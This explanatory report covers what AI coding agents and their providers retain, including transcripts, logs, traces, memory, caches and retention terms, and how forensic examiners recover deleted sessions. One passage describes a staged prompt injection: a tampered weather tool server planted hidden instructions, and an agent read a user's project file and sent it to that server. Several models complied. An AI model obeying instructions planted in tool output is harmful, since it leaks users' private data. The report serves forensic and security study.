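# What AI agent transcripts and memory stores retain, and who can recover it

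## What an AI agent records while it works

An AI agent is a program that connects a language model to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database, and lets the model use them one step at a time until it has finished a task. People use agents to write and repair code, answer email, keep calendars and look things up in company systems. The software that runs the agent records most of what happens, including the user's request, the model's output, each command and its result. Some of these records last a few minutes, and others remain until somebody deletes them. They accumulate on the user's machine, at the company that runs the model, and at any monitoring service the agent's developers have connected.

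Agents record a lot even when they work for one person. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) draws on the records of a single developer's coding agents from February to October 2026, which cover 29,260 sessions containing 462,448 tool calls.

### The agent loop

Agents of this kind run in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a text from standing instructions, a description of the available tools, a few facts about the machine (such as the current folder) and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a particular tool with particular arguments. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the tool output (whatever the command, file, web page or service returned) to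 the text, and sends the whole text again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer.

In a hypothetical example, a sales manager types one sentence asking a reporting agent to fix the weekly report, which is failing. The model responds with a call to open the report's settings file, which contains the address and password of the company database. The harness opens the file and appends its contents to the transcript. The model then calls for a database query to see what data the report receives, and the query returns fifty customer rows with names, email addresses and order totals. Somebody had renamed a column, so the model edits the report to match and tells the manager that it works again. The manager reads only that one-sentence message and doesn't see the password or the customer data.

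The password and the rows are now part of the history, and Codex resends the full history with each request. Bolin concedes that the total data sent therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length. If the reporting agent needs ten more model calls after opening the settings file, it sends the password to the model's provider ten times. If the manager later asks for an extra column in the same conversation, the agent sends the password again.

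### Transcripts, logs and traces

The basic record is the transcript, which stores the messages, model output, tool calls and tool results from one agent session. Researchers often call it a trajectory. For the reporting agent, the transcript is a file containing the manager's sentence, the call to open the settings file, the full contents of that file, the query, the fifty rows and the closing message, in that order. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of sessions that coding agents ran on the code-hosting site GitHub, shows how complete transcripts tend to be. Each log has the prompt, the model's reasoning text, every tool call with its arguments and result, and the number of tokens each step used. Tokens are the small chunks of text that providers count and charge for.

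Reasoning text is the least complete part of the transcript. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, by comparing images of a test machine's disk taken before and after each action. They call the transcript the richest artifact in the system. In forensic work, an artifact is any file, database entry or memory fragment from which an investigator can learn what happened. But OpenClaw can store only the reasoning that the model's provider chooses to return, and several providers now return a summary alongside an encrypted block.

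Keeping all this lets a harness resume a session, since it must resend the history to continue one. Anthropic's *Data usage* page gives this reason for the transcripts that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stores on the user's disk. Their default retention period, the time a record is kept before deletion, is 30 days.

Other purposes bring further records:

- Debugging. A runtime log is a file of the program's own events, such as connections, errors and the start and end of each tool run. OpenClaw's logs are short-lived: the program deletes log files older than 24 hours.
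- Billing. OpenClaw's transcripts carry token counts and a cost breakdown for each model message.
- Safety monitoring. Providers scan traffic for abuse. OpenAI runs automated safety checks even for some customers under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider undertakes not to keep their content.
- Training and product improvement. Anthropic lets people with consumer accounts choose whether their sessions may train future models, and by default does not train on commercial customers' code and prompts. A Claude Code user who sends a feedback report sends the full conversation with it.

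Users of Claude Code can also agree to upload a transcript after rating a session. Before the upload, the software redacts (removes or replaces) text that matches known patterns of access keys and tokens, but leaves file contents otherwise unchanged. A password that a database administrator made up follows no known pattern, so the reporting agent's password could well be uploaded.

A trace is a transcript, or part of one, that software copies to another system for monitoring, debugging or training. Forensic examiners also use the word for any leftover data. If the manager's company connects its agents to a monitoring dashboard, the steps of the report repair appear there a little later, and colleagues who have never used the manager's laptop can open them. OpenAI's *Tracing* guide describes a service that is on by default for new agent sessions and shows the input and output of every model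 response, along with the arguments and results of tool calls. Customers can export all of this to a different tracing product. In one example from the guide, an agent delegated work to two helper agents in a single turn that lasted 97 seconds, made ten tool calls and used 252,468 tokens.

Monitoring tools differ in what they record by default. Sentry's *Data Privacy* page states that the company's agent monitoring collects prompts, model responses, tool arguments and tool results unless the developer turns this off. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring data, makes the query text and the list of retrieved documents opt-in fields for searches, and warns that the query may be sensitive. Two companies running the same agent could therefore hold very different amounts of customer data in their monitoring systems just because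 their developers installed different products.

### Context window, compaction and prompt cache

The context window is the text that the model receives at one step. (Engineers also use the term for the maximum size of that text.) Just after the reporting agent's query, its window holds the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the manager's sentence, the settings file and the fifty rows. Harnesses do not usually store the window itself. Gruber and Hilgert found no persistent copy of it in OpenClaw, so an examiner has to approximate it from the transcript, the memory files and the configuration, any of which may have changed since. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's transcripts can also include the standing instructions, the tool definitions and the instruction files that the program loaded.

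When a long session outgrows the context window, compaction replaces the earlier part with a summary so that the rest fits. If the manager keeps the reporting agent busy all afternoon, the harness might replace the morning's forty steps with a paragraph about a renamed column and a working database login. Whether that paragraph includes the password depends on what the model writes. Early versions of Codex used a readable summary like this. Bolin explains that Codex now calls a special OpenAI service that returns a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that the user cannot read. Compaction shortens what the model receives but does not by itself remove anything from the disk.

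The prompt cache saves money. Each request repeats the previous one and adds a little, so the provider can store the partly computed input and reuse it when a later request begins with exactly the same text. When the reporting agent sends the fifty rows, the provider need not process the settings file again. OpenAI says its cache stores key-value tensors, the arrays of numbers a model computes as it processes text, not the text itself. The cached part can include tool calls and tool results. On current models an entry lasts at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours if the customer pays more, and OpenAI may keep it longer. Nobody can open such a cache and read a password in it, but OpenAI warns that someone could probe it by submitting guesses and watching for signs of a cache hit.

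### Memory that outlasts the session

Long-term memory is text that an agent stores for use in later sessions, such as a note that the manager wants totals in euros. In Claude Code the model writes these notes itself, and Anthropic turns the feature on by default for sessions on the user's own machine. The notes cover the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, ongoing projects, and where to find outside information. The harness loads an index of them, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, at the start of every conversation. The routine that deletes old transcripts skips these files, so a fact can remain for years after the session it came from, until the user or the model edits or deletes it.

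Derived memory is a summary, extracted fact or index entry that software makes from an earlier record. For the reporting agent, it might be a line in a project digest such as "fixed the weekly report in March, using the reporting login." *ParallelPilot* (2026), a tool for supervising several coding agents at once, stores three layers of the same work on disk: full event logs, a mid-length memory of decisions and progress, and brief summaries for the screen. A small language model writes the mid-length memory, which can include complete messages. Deleting the logs would not delete the other two layers. A system could guard against this with lineage, a record of which sources each derived memory came from. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works in *Always-On Agents* and found that the literature focuses more on how agents accumulate and retrieve stored state than on how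 to govern it or give it up. They note that nothing in a typical agent stops a deleted record from surviving in a derived copy.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and software uses embeddings to find similar texts. If the manager later asks about the "revenue summary", a search by embedding can find the note on the "weekly report", even though the phrases share no words. OpenClaw stores its embeddings in a database next to the chunks of text they represent, so anyone who copies the database also gets the readable text.

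### Where the password and the rows end up

The manager's one sentence may by now have produced copies in all of the following places.

| Place | What it may hold | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Local transcript | Password and rows, word for word | Default behaviour in most coding agents |
| Runtime log | Traces of the calls, sometimes their content | Depends on how much detail the harness logs |
| Working files | File snapshots, saved query results | If the agent edits the settings file or saves the rows |
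| Provider's log | Every request, hence password and rows many times over | Depends on the customer's retention terms |
| Prompt cache | Numbers computed from both | For minutes to hours, if the request is long enough |
| Monitoring service | Tool arguments and results | If a developer connected one and left content collection on |
| Memory summary and its index | Whatever the summary happened to include | If memory is on |
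| Feedback upload | The conversation, with or without redaction | If the user sends one |
| Backup | A copy of any local file above | If the machine has backups, and for as long as they last |

The local transcript is the most certain of these. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a tool reads a credentials file or a command prints a credential, the value goes into the transcript in plain text, protected only by the operating system's file permissions. The password may appear there twice, first in the output of the first tool call and again in the arguments of the second, if the model included it in the database command. The rest of the table varies between installations. An organisation can find out which rows apply to its agents by planting a canary, a made-up secret, in a settings file and then searching each store for it.

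### Why agents retain more than chatbots

A chatbot's record consists mostly of what the user typed or uploaded and what the model replied, all of which the user has already had access to. In an agent's record, such material is the minority. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to log them, and counted 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or nearly nine tool calls per prompt. Prompts make up about 2 per cent of all 11.6 million logged events, though progress messages inflate that total.

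In a forensic comparison, Gruber and Hilgert sorted the artifacts of OpenClaw into five categories (reasoning, configuration, memory, communication and actions), then did the same with the published inventory from an earlier study of the ChatGPT mobile app. The reasoning and action categories were effectively empty for ChatGPT, though Gruber and Hilgert note that the model may have run entirely on the provider's servers, which would leave no reasoning on the phone to find. Those two categories were also empty for AutoGen, a framework for building groups of agents, partly because its developers had dropped runtime logging and partly because the people who examined it had not looked for such records. The harness therefore determines whether the rich record that an agent's design makes possible is kept.

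Users can't easily tell what the agent has recorded. With some model providers, OpenClaw shows the user only the final text and leaves out the tool details, while the transcript on disk has everything. The sales manager never typed or saw the password and may not know that the report has one. If asked a month later whether any customer data had passed through the agent, the manager would honestly say no.

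### Oversight against exposure

An agent acts with its user's permissions, often while the user is doing something else. Gruber and Hilgert describe the central question after an incident as what the agent did, as distinct from what the user requested, knew or intended, and only a detailed record can answer it. If the reporting agent had deleted the fifty rows instead of reading them, the company would want the exact query, the output that preceded it and any reasoning the provider returned. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) therefore calls for a session log as complete as the harness can make it, including prompts, reasoning, replies and every tool call with its arguments and results.

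*Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that prompt content can be too sensitive to collect. Ordinary monitoring tools assume that a company can forward this content to a central collector, but the assumption fails for coding agents because the content includes private source code, credentials and unreleased features. Anyone else who gets hold of the file can read the same details that help an investigator.

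Researchers who publish agent logs have had to choose how much of them to release. *AgentLogs* took complete logs from public GitHub repositories, where any visitor can see every session, and did not need the developers' consent. Another dataset, TraceLab, gathered logs from developers' own machines and removed the prompts, tool inputs and agent output before release. This protects the developers but prevents readers from seeing what they asked the agents to do.

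## Recovering a session from the machine where the agent ran

Two months after the reporting agent fixed the weekly report, the company notices a stranger logging in to its database with the same password. An investigator wants to know whether the password came from the sales manager's laptop. The local transcript there is the copy most likely to have survived, but whether it did depends on which agent and version the manager used and what anyone has deleted since. The investigator also has to know which files to open. This is hard because agents write to many small files, vendors document only some of them, and an update can change the layout. Forensic researchers therefore run experiments to work out what each file holds.

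### Mapping the files

The usual experiment is differential forensic analysis. The researcher copies a test machine's entire disk, performs one action, copies the disk again and compares the two copies, called images. Any file that appeared, vanished or changed in between may be a trace of that action. The researcher then repeats the process for the next action. For example, after telling an agent to remember that the manager wants totals in euros, the researcher might find a new text file in the agent's memory folder and a few extra lines in its transcript.

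Gruber and Hilgert did this with OpenClaw version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual machine running Debian 13 Linux. They first read the program's source code to learn where it might store data. Then they installed it, set it up and held various conversations with it, saving an image after each step. Software compared each pair of images for files that the step had created, deleted, renamed, rewritten or only given a new timestamp, and a filter removed changes caused by the operating system's background activity. They then opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed. Because of that last check, an examiner can use the results to learn what each file records on a machine whose history nobody knows.

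The method works best when the same action always leaves the same trace, which is not true of agents. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every setting they could control and still got different results from identical requests. When they asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file of periodic tasks. The folder layout, configuration files and credential stores were the same each time, but anything the model wrote or chose could vary. An examiner can therefore rely on the known file layout to decide where to look, but the absence of a scheduled job does not prove that nobody asked for a reminder.

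### What OpenClaw keeps and what it loses

Nearly everything specific to OpenClaw sits in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. Each session has its own plain-text file with one record per line. One record contains a tool call's name and arguments, and another with the same identifier contains the output and the time. For shell commands, the file may also include the running time and an exit code, a number that indicates whether the command succeeded. When the user writes through the messaging app Telegram, the stored message includes the sender's display name, handle and numeric ID. Images and voice notes from the user go into a separate folder nearby.

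Long-term memory is also plain text. OpenClaw appends to a dated file when the user asks it to remember something. It keeps a curated memory file and a user profile with details such as time zone and current projects. The embedding database is an index over these files.

The credentials are in the same folder tree. OpenClaw stores the keys and login tokens for model providers in one file per agent, the WhatsApp credentials in another place, and the Telegram token directly in its main configuration file. Anyone who copies the whole folder gets both the conversations and the credentials for the accounts behind them.

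When a user deletes a session in OpenClaw, the program keeps the transcript. It renames the file in place, adding a marker and the time of deletion, and drops it from the index that lists sessions. If the manager had used OpenClaw and then deleted the session, it would no longer appear in the list, but the password and the fifty customer rows would still be on the disk in full. The new file name would also show the investigator when the manager deleted the session.

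Something similar happens with subagents, the temporary helpers to which the main agent hands part of a task. Depending on the cleanup setting, OpenClaw may remove a finished subagent from the session index, but the subagent's transcript often stays on disk. The opening instruction in that transcript is labelled "user" although the main agent wrote it, so an examiner could mistakenly attribute it to a person. OpenClaw also keeps a small register of subagent runs, and its entries may disappear as soon as the subagent finishes or, by default, an hour after it started.

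Runtime logs are the least durable of the files. OpenClaw applies its 24-hour limit when logging starts or when the logging settings change, so an investigator could erase logs just by opening the program. The logs can be used to check the transcript. A tool call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that somebody has edited the transcript. After a day or so, that comparison is usually no longer possible.

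Although OpenClaw never stores the context window, an examiner can recover parts of it. The transcript records what the agent read and wrote, but not edits the user made in a text editor, so it often contains earlier versions of memory files. OpenClaw also keeps dated backups of its configuration, and the last backup before an incident gives the approximate settings at the time. The session index may also list the files OpenClaw inserted into the model's input, with their lengths, but Gruber and Hilgert found that this list does not persist reliably.

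If a model returns its full reasoning as readable text, OpenClaw saves it. Current Claude and Gemini models return summaries along with encrypted blocks, and Gruber and Hilgert know of no way to recover the original reasoning from those blocks. They found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash comprehensive and useful. It is harder to determine whether the full reasoning or a summary correctly explains an agent's action.

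Their study covers one operating system and one version of a program that was changing quickly, and they did not test how long the files last over months of use. The findings about format and renaming come from code and files that anyone can inspect, so they are solid for that version, but a later version could handle deletion differently.

### When the model runs on the same machine

Some users run the model itself on their own computer. As of April 2026, OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists a setting for using Codex with a model served by LM Studio or Ollama, two programs that run models locally. No model provider then receives the requests, so that computer's disk may be the only place to find them.

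Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, examined Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, the engine on which the other two build. This study also compared disk images taken before and after the tools were installed and used. Murtuza installed each tool on Windows 11 and on Ubuntu Linux, ran the same ten prompts in each of the six setups, shut the machine down normally and searched the disk. Some prompts contained made-up keywords that would be easy to find later.

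Murtuza recovered all ten prompts and all ten answers from LM Studio's chat files on both operating systems, along with timestamps and the name of the model. Murtuza recovered all the prompts from Ollama but none of the answers, because its history file records only what the user typed at the command line. With llama.cpp, the result depended on how the user started the program. If the prompt was part of the launch command, the command-line shell had saved it in its history. If the user started the program in interactive mode and then typed the prompt, Murtuza recovered nothing from the disk.

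Ten prompts per setup is a small sample, but it is enough to show whether the program writes a file. The experiment can't show how long the files would survive in ordinary use, and it tested versions from August 2025.

An agent normally reaches a local model through a programming interface rather than the command line. Ollama's prompt history leaves out requests that arrive through the interface, so it would contain nothing from Codex. Ollama's server log might have the text if someone had switched on detailed logging. LM Studio does keep such requests in a separate store, where Murtuza found that a single file can exceed 500 megabytes under heavy use. It also caches the text of documents the user loads into a chat, and the cache can outlast the documents. A user who chose a local model for privacy could therefore have a second full copy of an agent's session on the same laptop.

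### After the user deletes a chat

Murtuza's recovery figures are for chats that nobody had deleted. Jeong, Lee and Park (2025), in *LangurTrace*, tested what remains after the user deletes them. On Windows 11, they held 100 chats in each of five local chat applications, deleted 50 through the application's own interface, and ran their extraction tool. Where an application accepted file uploads, they repeated the test with 100 files. The tool parsed every undeleted item, but the results for the deleted ones varied a great deal.

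| Application | Deleted chats recovered | Deleted uploads recovered | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan | 50 of 50 | Not tested | A detailed log repeated the conversations |
| Chatbox | 29 of 50 | 50 of 50 | Backups caught some chats; uploaded files stayed in storage |
| Msty | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | The program removed the message but not the attachment |
| LM Studio | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | No trace left in the file system |
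| GPT4All | 0 of 50 | Not reported | No trace left in the file system |

Jan's debugging log also contained the user's keys for cloud services in readable form. Jan's delete button removed chats from the chat store but not from the log. OpenClaw keeps renamed transcripts deliberately, whereas Jan's copies look like an oversight, but in both cases a user who presses "delete" is wrong to think the conversation is gone.

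LM Studio leaves the fullest record while the user keeps the chats, and apparently the least after the user deletes them. Murtuza is more optimistic about deleted chats, arguing that the program's chat files have such a regular structure that examiners can recover them from unallocated space, the part of the disk that the system has marked as free. This doesn't strictly conflict with the finding of Jeong and colleagues, who looked for files and did not search free space. But Murtuza gives no recovery rate, and many solid-state drives clear freed space on their own, which makes this kind of recovery less reliable.

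Deleted messages may also be recoverable from a database. Many chat applications store messages in SQLite, which keeps a database in an ordinary file. When a program deletes a row, SQLite by default marks the space as reusable and leaves the old text there until new data overwrites it. SQLite may also write recent changes to a side file first, so an older version of a row can remain in either file. Forensic tools reconstruct the rows from the free space and the side file. The text can no longer be recovered once the program has filled the space or rebuilt the database file. Msty keeps its chats in SQLite, so its zero in the table might well rise if someone tried this kind of recovery, but Jeong and colleagues left that test to future work.

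Sometimes the rows were never deleted. Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have repeatedly reported that their chat history vanished. According to a reply in one support thread, *All chat history dissapears after remote use*, an update can overwrite the index Cursor uses to list chats, while the chats often remain in the database. According to another thread, *Best practices with state.vscdb and state.vscdb.backup in Cursor*, even clearing the agent data from the main database leaves the agent's transcripts and the per-project storage in place. These are forum answers, not controlled tests, but they are detailed enough for a user to check.

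### Reading working memory

The data a program handles passes through the computer's working memory (RAM), even if the program never writes it to disk. An investigator can save a snapshot of that memory while the machine is still running and search it later. Murtuza thinks this may be the only way to recover a prompt from llama.cpp in interactive mode. Shutting down the machine destroys the evidence in memory, and closing the program usually does too.

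*With or Without Logs* (Satter, Salmon and colleagues, 2026) presents MCPRecon, a tool that recovers an agent's tool use from a memory snapshot. It looks for messages in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents discover and call outside tools. Every MCP message has the same basic structure, so MCPRecon picks out the programs likely to be involved and searches their memory for words that the protocol always uses. It tries to extract a complete message around each match, discards anything that breaks the protocol's rules, and pairs requests with answers by their shared identifiers. The output lists the tools the agent could use, the calls it made, the arguments it passed and the results it got.

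The researchers tested Codex and GitHub Copilot, each with three tool servers, on a virtual machine with 8 gigabytes of memory. They gave each of the six combinations three prompts, one that made the agent list the available tools and two that made it use one, and then took a snapshot. MCPRecon recovered the messages for all 18 prompts. When they ran both agents through all the prompts on the same machine before taking a single snapshot, MCPRecon recovered the messages for 12 of the 18, seven of Codex's nine and five of Copilot's nine. All three of Copilot's tool listings were missing.

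Satter and colleagues attribute the losses to the agents reusing memory as they worked. They warn that a missing message is not evidence that the call never happened. The drop from 18 to 12 occurred with only two agents and a short script, and the losses would presumably be greater on a developer's laptop after a day's work. The order of events is also uncertain, because messages need not include a timestamp. MCPRecon sorts them by identifier, which works only if the software numbers its requests in sequence, and the standard does not require this.

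The recovered messages can contain details that the user's screen doesn't show. In a staged attack, researchers altered a weather server so that its fourth answer contained hidden instructions. The agent, running in Cursor, then read a file from the user's project and sent the contents to the server inside what looked like another weather request. The attack worked with two of the four models tested, Composer 1 and Gemini 3 Flash. The user saw a brief note that the agent had read a file and a second weather call that was easy to mistake for a retry. The messages in memory show which server sent the instructions and what it received, even if an intruder has deleted the logs.

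Claude Code has a debugging command that saves a snapshot of the running program's memory to disk. Anthropic warns that the file contains the full conversation and any credentials the program held at the time. Neither the age-based cleanup nor the command for purging a project's data deletes these files, so someone who once took a snapshot to diagnose a slow session may still have a copy of a password on disk, whatever their retention settings.

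### Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

The three coding agents that an investigator is likely to find on an office laptop keep broadly the same kinds of record. *AI Agents X Digital Forensics 02*, by the French security company Intrinsec, catalogues the files that Codex leaves on Windows, and *AI Agents X Digital Forensics 03* does the same for Claude Code. Both agents record a conversation in two places, a short history of the user's prompts and a full session file that includes the agent's replies. An investigator who found only the prompt history on the manager's laptop would see one sentence about a broken report and would have no reason to suspect that a password was involved.

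Cursor depends more on databases. A forum user named Erick quotes its documentation as saying that chat history is stored in a local SQLite database. A reply in the thread *Chat history gone after PC restart* adds that transcripts are separate local files with no server copy. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026), which describes a toolkit from the security company SpecterOps, also covers the types of file that each of the three agents leaves.

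| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sessions | Plain-text files, grouped by project | Plain-text files, grouped by date | Transcript files grouped by project, plus databases |
| Prompts alone | Separate history with time, project and session | Separate history with time and session | Separate history file |
| Login credentials | Own file; settings may hold further keys | Own file with keys and access tokens | Settings for connected tools may point to credentials |
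| Settings and permissions | Local files | Local files | Local files |
| Long-term memory | Text notes, on by default | Off by default | Not covered by these sources |
| Default local retention | 30 days for most sessions | No period in the log, database or memory settings | No automatic deletion, by a user's account |

Claude Code has the clearest retention rule of the three, though it has several exceptions. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, it deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, and users can shorten that to as little as one day. Since version 2.1.248, it has kept sessions that the user started or last continued in Anthropic's desktop products, regardless of age, unless someone sets a separate limit. Earlier versions deleted them along with the rest. Claude Code may pause the cleanup if it cannot read its settings file, and certain automated runs skip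 it. The cleanup runs when Claude Code starts, according to the news site dev.ua, which relayed a report in The Register. So a manager who stopped using the agent after a week might still have every transcript a year later.

In the case of the stranger in the database, a laptop in daily use has probably lost the transcript by the time anyone looks, unless the manager had changed the deletion setting. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had 379 megabytes of Claude Code sessions on disk, disliked the automatic deletion and published a setting that postpones it for 274 years. According to dev.ua, other users complained that their history had disappeared without warning, and Anthropic replied that the limit was a security measure and had always been in the instructions. A user can also stop Claude Code from writing transcripts at all. The purge command deletes a project's transcripts, memory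 notes, saved file versions and matching prompt history, but leaves temporary working files for the operating system to remove.

OpenAI's Codex documentation is less helpful on this point. It lists settings for where Codex puts its logs and state database, and detailed age limits for memory. If the user turns memory on, Codex by default draws on sessions up to 30 days old that have been idle for at least six hours, including those that involved web searches or MCP tools. These limits determine which sessions feed the memory, but they do not delete the session files. Kramer's list also includes a folder of archived Codex sessions, so archiving a session may only move its file. An organisation that needs a definite figure can check the date of the oldest session file on a few machines that have been in use for some time.

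Cursor's local database can accumulate old agent data for weeks without removing it. In the thread *State.vscdb grew from 3.1 GB → 97 GB (macOS)*, a heavy user reports that the database had reached 97 gigabytes by mid-July, about 91 of them agent data. The user had been running many agents across several large projects and had not seen any automatic clearing. This is a single report, so it doesn't establish how Cursor generally retains data.

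### Who can open the files

The user can recover a session without any special tool. The transcripts are text, and searching the right folder for the word "password" takes seconds. Only the operating system's file permissions protect Claude Code's transcripts. They keep out other ordinary accounts on the same computer, but an administrator can normally read every account's files. An employer that administers the laptop can therefore usually open the manager's sessions, directly or from a company backup.

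Police who seize the device can do the same if they can unlock it. For the recovery figures, Murtuza assumes that the examiner has legal authority and that the owner has not used full-disk encryption or shredded any files. Without the key to an encrypted disk, an examiner would recover nothing from it, whichever of the three tools the owner had used. Murtuza also argues that warrants should be specific, because people type medical, financial and personal matters into a local model believing that nobody else will see them. An agent's transcript can also contain other people's data, such as the fifty customers' rows that the manager never saw.

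The same problem exists on phones. Comeaux, Spinosa and colleagues (2026) examined six Android AI companion apps, with more than 25 million combined downloads, and found that the apps often stored sensitive information on the device, including readable conversations and login tokens. The researchers used an emulated phone with full system access, which an ordinary thief would not have.

Malware that runs under the user's own account needs no further privileges, because the operating system treats it as the user. According to Kramer, it would find session files that show which projects the user is working on, the names of internal servers, the commands the agent ran, and sometimes credentials in those commands or their output. It would also find configuration files that show which folders the user has marked as trusted, which actions the agent may take without asking, and which outside services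 the agent can reach. Valid login tokens could let an intruder act as the user. Kramer argues that the files are useful to an intruder even when they contain no secrets, because they describe a person's job and access in one place. On the manager's laptop, a single transcript would contain the database's address, the password and a working example of a query.

Any program that can read the files as the user can also change them. A practitioner's blog post, *Lab Notes*, reports that Claude Code's session logs have no protection against tampering, so an intruder on a developer's machine can edit or delete them. In the practitioner's lab, one simple request led the agent to run 97 commands, too many for most people to remember or to notice if some were missing. The post recommends sending agent logs to a protected destination and raising an alert when someone deletes or alters them in bulk.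 For the company with the stranger in its database, this would have kept the transcript past the 30-day limit and out of the intruder's reach, but it would also have created another copy of the password.

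## Finding the copies that model providers and other services keep

If the manager's laptop no longer holds the transcript, the investigator can look for copies elsewhere. After the reporting agent read the password and the fifty customer rows, it sent them to the model's provider with every request. Tool vendors and monitoring services may have received them too. How long these copies last depends mainly on the contract, and the terms for the same model differ between a personal subscription, a company workspace and an API (the interface a company's own software uses to call the model). Nearly everything known about those terms comes from the companies' own statements, which outsiders can rarely check.

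### Personal accounts, workspaces and the API

In a personal ChatGPT account, a saved chat stays until the user deletes it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the account at once and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, unless OpenAI has already separated it from the account or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. Deleting a chat doesn't delete files saved to the account's file library, so if the manager had uploaded the customer list and saved it there, the list would remain. Temporary chats don't appear in the history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days.

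Anthropic also removes a deleted chat from its storage within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my data?*, and these consumer terms cover Claude Code when someone signs in with a personal plan. If users let Anthropic train on their sessions, it keeps the data for up to five years in de-identified form. De-identification might well leave a database password in place, because a password doesn't identify a person. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but doesn't remove it from training runs already under way or models already trained.

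In a company workspace, an administrator usually sets the retention period, as in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Owners of a Claude Enterprise account can choose any period of 30 days or more, but Anthropic applies it only to chats, projects and artifacts (documents made in a chat). It does not apply to Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic hosts, or to features that run Claude Code in the cloud. A company that has set 30 days for its chats may therefore be keeping agent sessions for much longer.

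Some organisations have another copy they may not expect. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company stores transcripts of Claude Code sessions that ran on users' own machines and makes them available through its Compliance API, which organisations use for audits. It keeps them for six years unless the organisation has set its own finite period. If this applies to the manager's company, Anthropic could still have a transcript that Claude Code deleted from the laptop after 30 days. The Compliance API does not capture local sessions under zero data retention.

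When a company calls the API from its own software, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. It separately stores the data that a feature needs to work, which it calls application state. Its Responses interface stores each response for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. Hosted conversations, uploaded files and search indexes remain until the customer deletes them. Two months after the report repair, the abuse logs should be gone, but if the agent's developers used hosted conversations, the password is probably still there and the company can retrieve it without asking anyone.

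Anthropic's statements about API data retention differ slightly. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic promises to delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days. In *API and data retention*, it says it does not keep conversation content by default, except for its strongest models. A customer who needs a firm figure should assume 30 days.

| Route | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
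| Personal account | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years if the user allows training |
| Company workspace | Administrators set the period in Enterprise and Edu | Until deletion, or a period the owner sets (30 days or more) in Enterprise |
| API, default | Abuse logs up to 30 days; some stored features until deletion | Up to 30 days; some stored features until deletion |
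| API, zero data retention | No content in abuse logs, with exceptions | No storage after the response, with exceptions |
| Content flagged for safety | Longer than 30 days where needed to prevent harm | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |

The seven-year figure in the table applies to the scores that Anthropic's automated systems give a session, not to its text. Anthropic keeps whatever a user submits with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a bug report for five years, so if a manager reported a fault in the session, Anthropic may keep the password for five years instead of 30 days.

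### Zero data retention

Customers have to apply for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider agrees not to keep their content. Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation, so a company that opens a second account for a new team does not automatically get ZDR for it.

Both providers exclude a lot from zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's API arrangement doesn't cover its consumer plans, its web console or the ordinary Teams and Enterprise products, though Claude Code on Enterprise has its own ZDR offering. It also excludes features that must store data to work. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days and data from its code execution containers for up to 30. The API does not block these features for ZDR customers, so one line in a developer's program can move some of the data outside the arrangement without any error message. For organisations set up for health data under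 US law, the API rejects requests for most of the excluded features.

OpenAI forces storage off in its Responses interface for zero data retention (ZDR) customers, but features outside the arrangement may still store data. After written notice, OpenAI can also make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, and it then applies one of two substitutes. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs that its staff do not read unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and people may read it.

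Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep a session's inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag the session. OpenAI still keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material, so that people can review and report them.

### Safety monitoring and who may read the records

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew zero data retention (ZDR) by default from its strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of them, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to the 5.2 versions released in November, and sets a minimum retention period of 30 days. The requirement applies on every platform that offers these models. When customers use Claude through Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Amazon Bedrock, the retained data stays in that cloud under Google's or Amazon's terms.

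Anthropic's reason for retaining data is that some misuse is invisible in a single request. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Each looks like an isolated oddity, and only a system that has kept the earlier ones can recognise the pattern. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the theft of customers' credentials, which Anthropic considers hard to detect without watching traffic over time. Both arguments are plausible, but Anthropic has not published figures showing how much abuse the 30-day retention catches.

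By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when the automated systems have flagged something, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Banks, hospitals and law firms still objected, because many of them work under rules about who may see certain records, and those rules rarely allow a reviewer at a software company to see them.

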